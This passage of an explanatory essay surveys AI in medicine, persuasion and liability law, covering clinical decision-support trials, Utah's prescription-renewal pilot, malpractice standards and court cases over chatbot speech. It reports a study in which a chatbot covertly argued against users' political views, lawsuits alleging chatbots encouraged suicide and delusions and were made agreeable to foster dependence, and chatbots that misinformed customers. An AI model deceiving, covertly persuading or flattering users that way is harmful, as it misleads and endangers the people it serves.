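A better-designed chatbot could recover some of the missing information. AMIE does this by asking questions, summarising what it has understood and inviting corrections. Google has also tested a structured assistant for people preparing for a doctor's visit, in a randomised study that it offered to 5,960 American adults. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports that people who used the assistant were more likely to feel prepared than those who used a basic chatbot.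 The study did not test whether the assistant helped people pick the right condition from a list.

### When clinicians use it

A trained clinician should be better than a member of the public at judging a model's suggestions. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. An AI tool reads their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, the clinician has to read a warning before continuing but can then ignore it.

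*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without a decision-support tool that ran on GPT-4o. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or for Penda Health, which runs the clinics.

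A randomised trial then tested whether patients got better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covers 9,691 patients whom 103 clinical officers treated between April and July 2025. Blinded reviewers again found that clinicians with the tool produced better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, according to the medical reference service epocrates. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of their patients and 2.0 per cent of the others, ReachMD reports. The difference was not statistically significant.

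The tool could still be useful despite this result. If the two groups were about the same size, one had roughly 107 failures and the other 97. Chance alone could move the difference by about 0.6 percentage points either way, so the tool might have reduced failures by almost a fifth or increased them by considerably more. Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that fewer errors on paper mean healthier patients, at least within two weeks.

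*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a US study since updated with 2026 models, used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. In the study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked.

Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but the plans still scored below those of the best models working alone. When the doctors used GPT-5.4, they sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left out its good advice. Including that advice would have made their plans better than the model's, because they knew some useful things that the model missed. But leaving it out hurt their plans more than this knowledge helped.

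When Wu and colleagues scored AI systems working alone, the systems' advice could have caused severe harm in between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. Doing nothing at all could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases.

Doctors sometimes defer to AI as well. Fortune mentions a study in which 67 per cent of physicians who had first recommended against treating a patient changed their minds after AI suggested treatment, which is reassuring only if the AI was right.

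### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state relaxed its usual rules for the company under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which lets the system renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

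To renew a prescription, patients confirm their identity on a website and answer a chatbot's questions about their health (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic.

Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can handle that class alone. Fortune (2026) reported in January that they will then check a random 10 per cent. The pilot's first results, published in May, cover the stage when doctors still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with its recommendations 91 per cent of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription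 refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review.

Before the pilot, Doctronic told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Those were urgent care cases that the company itself had reviewed, so the figure was not a good guide to renewals.

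At the rates in the May results, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. If doctors checked only one in ten, they would see six or seven of the 65, and the rest would go to the pharmacy. How much that matters depends on why the doctors disagreed. Some may have wanted a blood test first, while others may have seen a dangerous interaction. Doctors also disagree with each other, and the published results do not include how often two of them would differ over the same renewal. Delaying a renewal is also risky, since a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may have a stroke.

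The first 250 reviews would probably also miss rare dangers. If the system made a life-threatening mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78 per cent chance (0.999^250) that those 250 reviews included none. The later spot checks would eventually find such a mistake, but probably after some patients had taken the drug.

Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, and its members said it had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. These objections will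 have more force once the system renews prescriptions on its own.

Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems with it. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI and, the company says, holds it to the same standard as a doctor. "We will take the risk," its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK. An injured patient can therefore claim against an insured company, but the insurance doesn't determine what the patient has to prove. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled whether the company has a doctor's responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

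As with driverless cars, a court could compare the system with a careful person by asking whether a careful doctor would have renewed the prescription.

### Could it be negligent not to use AI?

To win a malpractice case, a patient normally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. The standard is usually the skill and caution of a reasonably competent doctor in the same field. A doctor can therefore be wrong without being negligent. If she misses a rare disease that most of her colleagues would also have missed, she has probably met the standard.

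Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argued that better AI would change what the standard requires, with consequences that nobody intended:

1. AI becomes demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis.
2. Malpractice law then requires doctors to use it, because a careful doctor would choose the more accurate method.
3. Doctors who overrule the AI risk being sued if it turns out to be right, so they increasingly leave the diagnosis to it.
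4. Hospitals need fewer specialists, and medical students choose other fields.
5. Few doctors are left who can check the AI or supply independent diagnoses for it to learn from, and the quality of diagnosis may fall.

In an invented example, an AI system correctly diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients. The doctor who reviews its diagnoses would have been right about 800 on her own. She corrects 40 of the system's 100 mistakes but replaces 90 of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones. She ends up right about 850 patients, 50 more than if she had worked alone and 50 fewer than if she had accepted all of the system's diagnoses.

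If the AI is right with probability *p*, she wrongly overrides a share *b* of its correct advice, and she corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, then her final accuracy is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Her review improves on the AI only if *c*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong diagnosis as a right one, and at 98 per cent, more than 49 times as likely. So as AI improves, a doctor needs better judgement to improve its diagnoses by checking them.

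| Doctor's response to the AI | Right advice overridden | Mistakes corrected | Patients diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides often | 90 | 40 | 850 |
| Checks skilfully | 20 | 40 | 920 |
| Checks after losing practice | 20 | 5 | 885 |

Patients get the most correct diagnoses when a doctor checks the AI's answers skilfully, but the law might discourage her from doing so. Each of the 20 patients whose correct diagnosis she overrode could cite the AI's answer in the file as evidence against her, while the 40 whose wrong diagnosis she corrected would have no reason to sue. If she accepted every answer, she could defend each mistake by saying she had followed the most accurate method available, but 20 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong diagnosis. If she then lost the ability to check, changing the law later would not prevent those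 extra errors.

The count treats all mistakes as equally bad. Even the doctor who overrides often would be doing more good than harm if the 40 mistakes she corrected were missed heart attacks and the 90 she introduced were wrong names for a rash.

Courts rely heavily on professional practice when they set the standard of care, which supports the objection that doctors have no duty to use AI until most of their colleagues do. But courts do not always accept professional practice as the standard. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young woman a simple eye pressure test that would have detected her glaucoma, even though the profession did not routinely test people under 40. A court might reason the same way about a cheap AI check that reliably caught a serious disease. The decision was unusual, though, and English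 law gives more weight to what responsible doctors do.

Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that AI's better average results are not enough to oblige doctors to use or rely on it. On her view, they have that duty only if their institution has endorsed the AI and they have enough information about how it works to make an informed judgement about the individual patient. The first condition is sensible, partly because AI systems differ so much. A doctor could satisfy a general duty to use AI with a system whose advice could cause severe harm in a quarter of cases, or with one whose rate is 3 per cent. A hospital is much better placed than a single doctor to tell them apart.

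Her second condition is harder to defend. Doctors prescribe many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. An explanation from the AI also might not help a doctor decide when to override it. In the AMIE clinic study, the system became more confident as a conversation went on, but its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues concluded that showing doctors the model's reasoning was unlikely to improve their diagnoses.

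The argument is currently weakest in its evidence that AI helps patients. To win damages, a patient has to show that using AI would probably have prevented the harm. That would be hard for one of Penda's patients, given the trial's result, but easier for someone whose emergency doctor missed a diagnosis that a widely used model makes every time from the same notes.

No court appears to have held a doctor negligent for failing to consult AI. Adam Rodman, who helped lead the emergency and AMIE clinic studies, says there is no formal framework for accountability when AI makes a diagnosis. Wu and colleagues note that, in practice, developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Doctors therefore carry the risk if they follow bad advice or reject good advice.

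To prevent over-reliance, Froomkin and colleagues would change the standard of care so that physicians keep a meaningful role in diagnosis. Whether that would help patients depends on which row of the table describes real doctors. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study were closer to the doctor who often overrides the AI, so requiring their involvement could make care worse than leaving it to the best models. But the same study showed that doctors and AI could do better together than either did alone. A hospital could try to achieve this by having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which would keep them in practice and show how often they are right when they disagree with it.

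## Persuasion, and harm done in conversation

People who asked chatbots about their symptoms often ignored correct advice. Yet AI models that researchers instruct to persuade people do so better than expert human persuaders, at least in typed conversation. In ordinary use, the models have far fewer chances to change people's minds. But some people talk to chatbots at length about very personal matters, and families and state governments are suing over conversations that they say encouraged suicide, delusions or violence.

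### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with members of the public, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

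Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
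|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted eight hours and used a tool that showed debaters what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. It increased their effect on opinion by about one point, which could be due to chance. Even the most persuasive debater moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

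The canvassers also competed with AI to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had raised more than £800,000. After a ten-minute conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

AI seems to persuade people more than human debaters do by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all groups, those who made more claims persuaded people more. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did.

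The set-up favoured fast typing. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start a reply while they waited, and canvassers normally work face to face. AI's lead might well be smaller in a spoken conversation, where it could not deliver 294 words in a second. The effects also faded over time. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

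### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to sit through a political argument, which few people would ask a chatbot for. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that arrangement. They built their own chatbot and paid registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

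- For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- Another group used an unaltered chatbot throughout.
- The remaining group used the unaltered chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly UBI by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The uncertainty range for the smaller figure is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

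The secret instruction had a smaller effect partly because UBI rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never saw a mention, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because about half the users whose chatbot had the secret instruction did see its argument. If they had changed their views as much as people in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about half that of the open conversation instead of a tenth. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, against 212 in the open one.

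The timing of the surveys probably also widened the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas many users in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks before they were surveyed. If the 21 points faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about three would be left after several months. This is a rough estimate because the topics and participants were different.

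The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Hackenburg and colleagues show how persuasive AI is once someone agrees to argue with it, while Velez and colleagues show how much influence it has when people use it for their own purposes. A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If a company covertly moved a million users by 1 point, it would change 10,000 answers. It would need about 48,000 people to agree to open conversations to change as many answers that way, even if each conversation had a 21-point effect.

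Covert persuasion also made users slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it, although they used it as much as other users did. A company whose chatbot argued harder would be easier to catch. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on subjects where people hold firmer views than they do on UBI.

### Does the speaker have to mean it?

In the UBI experiment, the same models argued for the policy to its opponents and against it to its supporters. They did not need to believe either side to have an effect, and neither do people. A barrister argues for whoever hires her, and competitive debaters often argue for a side the organisers choose.

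Sincerity matters when a listener treats it as evidence. If a friend says she would take the job in your position, her advice is useful partly because she knows you and means what she says. A chatbot that writes "I'm worried about you" invites the same trust, but someone who confides in it may be relying on a feeling that isn't there.

Lying usually means saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it cannot lie in that sense, but its user can still be deceived, and a person may have intended the deception. In the UBI experiment, the covert plan came from the researchers who wrote the chatbot's instructions, and in a real campaign it would come from the company or its client. So the listener is equally entitled to accurate information, and to know whose interests the speaker serves, whether or not the speaker feels anything.

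A greater power to deceive strengthens that claim because it leaves listeners less able to protect themselves. Checking the 37 factual claims in a 14-minute conversation would take over an hour, at two minutes each. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. The duty to be accurate therefore has to fall mainly on whoever builds and deploys the system, since they can test it and change how it behaves.

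### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to Dawn. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, which developed the chatbot, and Google, which allegedly helped develop it.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars claims over harmful speech even when the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide. It added that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, as AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts.

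Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue in May 2025. She treated the app as a product under Florida law where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas it expressed. Middle Tennessee State University reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". She did, however, let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. Mealey's (2025), in *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds*, overstated this as a ruling that the output is not protected speech. She left the question open, as *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out.

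Conway also allowed the claims against Google to go ahead. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At this stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. So Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death.

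The free-speech group FIRE called the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and noted that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle this and several other families' suits, without disclosing the terms (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The parties settled before a jury had weighed the evidence, and the settlement did not establish who was at fault.

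### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They coordinated their complaints, which share long identical passages, but each filed separately in their own state's courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The states suing OpenAI mainly allege that it told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They say that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly emotional so that users would depend on it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. These allegations have not been proven. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according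 to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, though "no system can be perfect" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*). The company wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and every incident in the complaints may predate that release, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of the new protections do not work as intended.

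OpenAI also says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). That average is weak evidence about the users at greatest risk. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and one used it for six hours, the average would be 13.5 minutes.

Other states have chosen different legal theories. Florida's complaint in June named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and treated ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web (2026). California sued in November and called the company a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

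The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which avoids some of the hardest questions in Garcia's case. A state can win by showing that the company's safety claims were misleading, without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. Many such laws do not require intent to deceive, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

### Speech, service or product

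A family that sues over a death cannot avoid those questions so easily, because what it has to prove depends on how the court classifies the chatbot's words.

| Classification | What the claimant has to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protected speech | That the words fall within an exception, such as incitement or fraud | The exceptions usually require a wrongful intention |
| Service | That the company failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused the harm | There is little settled practice to show what a careful company would do |
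| Product | That a defect in the design or warnings caused the harm | Courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products |

Incitement, for example, is speech intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. A person who urges someone to commit a violent attack may well have that intention, but a chatbot that writes the same words may intend nothing, and its developer presumably did not want the attack. If courts gave a chatbot's output the full protection of human speech, a victim could have less recourse against the developer than against a person who said the same thing.

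Under the product approach, the claimant does not need to prove anyone's state of mind. American courts commonly ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect or, as in the Tesla case, whether a reasonable alternative design was available. But they have mostly declined to apply product law to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a book to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, by comparing the charts to a compass.

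A chatbot resembles both a product and speech. Conway's distinction between defects in the app and the ideas it expresses works well for a missing age check, but less well for agreeableness, which is central to the states' complaints. A developer can train a model to agree with its users, so the alleged defect is a tendency to say certain things.

A developer can decide in advance how a chatbot should respond when users describe their distress, which is a good reason to treat this part of its behaviour as design. One could object that a publisher also chooses the tone of its novels, and courts do not make it rewrite them in case a vulnerable reader comes to harm. But a novel is the same for every reader and cannot respond to what one of them says, so a publisher lacks the developer's control over individual conversations.

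Whichever classification a court chooses, the family still has to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is difficult because suicide usually has several causes. The persuasion experiments do not help much, since they measured adults' opinions about policy and not the effect of months of conversation on a distressed teenager. The weak effect of covert persuasion is not reassuring here either, because UBI rarely came up, while someone in distress may bring up suicide themselves and return to it every day.

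### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled part of this question in law. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older rules continue to apply to earlier ones.

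A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, the needs of the group it is meant for, and any ability to keep learning after its release. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data.

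Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot in January 2027 and updates it in March to make it more agreeable. The chatbot then encourages a user's delusions, and he needs hospital treatment. His claim would go as follows:

1. The manufacturer can often escape liability by showing that a product was probably safe when it went on sale. This company cannot use that defence if the March update caused the defect, because it controlled the update. The same applies if it failed to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.
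2. The user has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. If he presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results.
3. If the company does not disclose what the court orders, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

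These rules shift some of the burden to the party that has the records. In the US, Garcia would have had to prove her case without such presumptions. But European companies keep some defences. They are generally not liable if they can prove that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control. That would be hard to prove for excessive agreeableness, because AI companies already test for it.

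The new rules can also apply to a chatbot first released before December 2026. If an update changes the chatbot substantially, the directive treats the changed version as a new product from the date of the update.

The directive keeps some of the distinction between products and ideas. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The preamble to the new directive also states that information is not a product. A chatbot company could therefore argue that information harmed its user, and the user could reply that defective software produced the information. The user has the better argument when the fault is a general tendency of the model, but the company's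 argument is stronger when the fault is a single wrong fact.

The directive also does not cover purely financial loss. A customer who loses money because an airline's chatbot misstates a refund policy has to rely on other law, under which a company may have to stand by what its chatbot says.

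## AI that speaks and decides for an organisation

When a chatbot misinforms a customer or a program rejects a job applicant, the organisation may argue that it isn't responsible for the AI's mistake. Courts in Canada and Germany have rejected that defence, and California has banned it. It is harder to say who should pay when the organisation had no practical way of finding the fault.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

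Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November, the day before the return flight. The airline refused, although one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

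Moffatt brought a small claim for C$880 against Air Canada in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said that Air Canada's argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes those words to the airline, but they are Rivers's description of its position. Air Canada's actual argument was broader and would also have excused it for what its human staff told customers. Comparing the chatbot to an employee would not have helped the airline, because employers normally answer for their employees' mistakes at work. Rivers treated the chatbot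 as part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site.

He decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but could not say why a customer should trust that page more.
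4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result, having flown at short notice only because of the promised discount.

The use of AI could have mattered to the third part. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had little evidence beyond the wrong answer. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say. That fairly describes the result, but an airline that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might have done better. Air Canada also referred to its contract terms without producing them, so the case does not settle whether suitable terms would have protected it.

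Rivers awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. He made two C$10 mistakes when adding up the fares, and by his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.

### Google's summaries and a clinic's chatbot

Google often puts an AI-written summary above its search results. Munich's Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) ruled on 28 May that these summaries are Google's own statements. When someone searched for a Munich publisher, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary then began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to companies it had no connection to. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

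The publisher complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the email and referred the publisher to an online form. Eight days later, a similar summary was still appearing.

German courts usually hold a search engine liable for other people's content only once someone has told it about an obvious violation. Google relied on that rule and on several other defences, all of which the court rejected:

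- Google said it was only displaying information from other websites. The court found that the summary had its own wording and structure, and made claims that were in none of the sources.
- Google said users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared them to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false statement there even if further reading would correct it.
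- Google relied on earlier rulings that protect search engines because the internet would be unusable without them. The court said this was true of links but not of summaries, which Google could check against their sources without contacting anyone.
- Google said the summary had since changed. The court replied that the algorithm might produce the same claims again.

The court was also concerned that victims would have nobody to sue. The websites that Google cited had never made the false claims, so the publisher had no case against them. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, a false claim that took some investigation to disprove could have stayed up.

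Google could also invoke freedom of expression, but the Munich court gave this less weight because the summary was an algorithm's output and not anyone's conviction. In Garcia's case against Character Technologies, the American judge left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. It did not award damages, and this kind of order does not require proof of carelessness. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was set to appeal.

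Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's trademark claim over summaries that recommended cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reconciles the two rulings by noting that the Berlin summaries stayed close to their sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin court's approach, which treats Google as an intermediary, and warns that making Google liable for every summary would encourage it to suppress too much. Such over-suppression is a real drawback, although suppressing claims that appear in no source would lose very little.

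Google produces too many summaries to realistically check each one in advance. Schneier estimates that it produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and five trillion searches a year. That estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a hundredth of it would be 160 a second. The Munich court left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains. A duty to check only after a complaint would be much easier to meet.

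A much smaller company, the beauty clinic Aesthetify, had lost a similar case in the Higher Regional Court in Hamm on 12 May. When asked whether the two doctors who run the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, its chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had that qualification, and the clinic's website had never claimed that they did.

The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no person had decided on the answer and that nobody could tell what had caused it. The court accepted that no person had decided on the individual answer, according to the judgment published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. But it held the clinic responsible because the clinic had decided to use the chatbot and could influence its answers. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the question was new.

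### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City set up a chatbot called MyCity to help people start and run businesses. It gave some answers that nobody at City Hall had programmed. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how it told people they could take a cut of their workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment.

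Suppose a café owner followed the advice on tips and took $50 a week in tips from each of four workers for 26 weeks. The workers could claim the $5,200 back from her, because the bad advice did not make taking tips legal. She would probably struggle to recover the money from the city, since American courts rarely hold a government to mistaken advice from its staff. No court appears to have decided such a claim over MyCity.

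Legally, then, she might be no worse off than if a city clerk had misinformed her. In practice, though, a chatbot can mislead more people than a clerk, because it can give the same wrong answer to every business owner who asks.

Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose a rule that would help the café owner. They would classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, much as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves. Farrar reports that they compare MyCity to a Pomeranian, a low-risk animal with a clear owner who must correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. The café owner would then have a stronger claim over bad advice from the chatbot than over bad advice from a clerk. This could be justified, because a city can test a chatbot on common questions about wages and tips before releasing it to the public.

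### *Mobley v. Workday*

An AI system can also make or shape an organisation's decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that every one rejected him. He sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California.

American discrimination law mainly covers employers, but it also covers their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case continue on the theory that Workday was an agent. If employers had given Workday the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, as Mobley alleged, Workday was performing a traditional hiring function for them and could be directly liable. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable, even if employers used them to sort applicants, because spreadsheets do not reject or advance applicants.

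Workday is the alleged agent, since a court cannot order a program to pay damages. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) less accurately describes Workday's screening tool as the agent.

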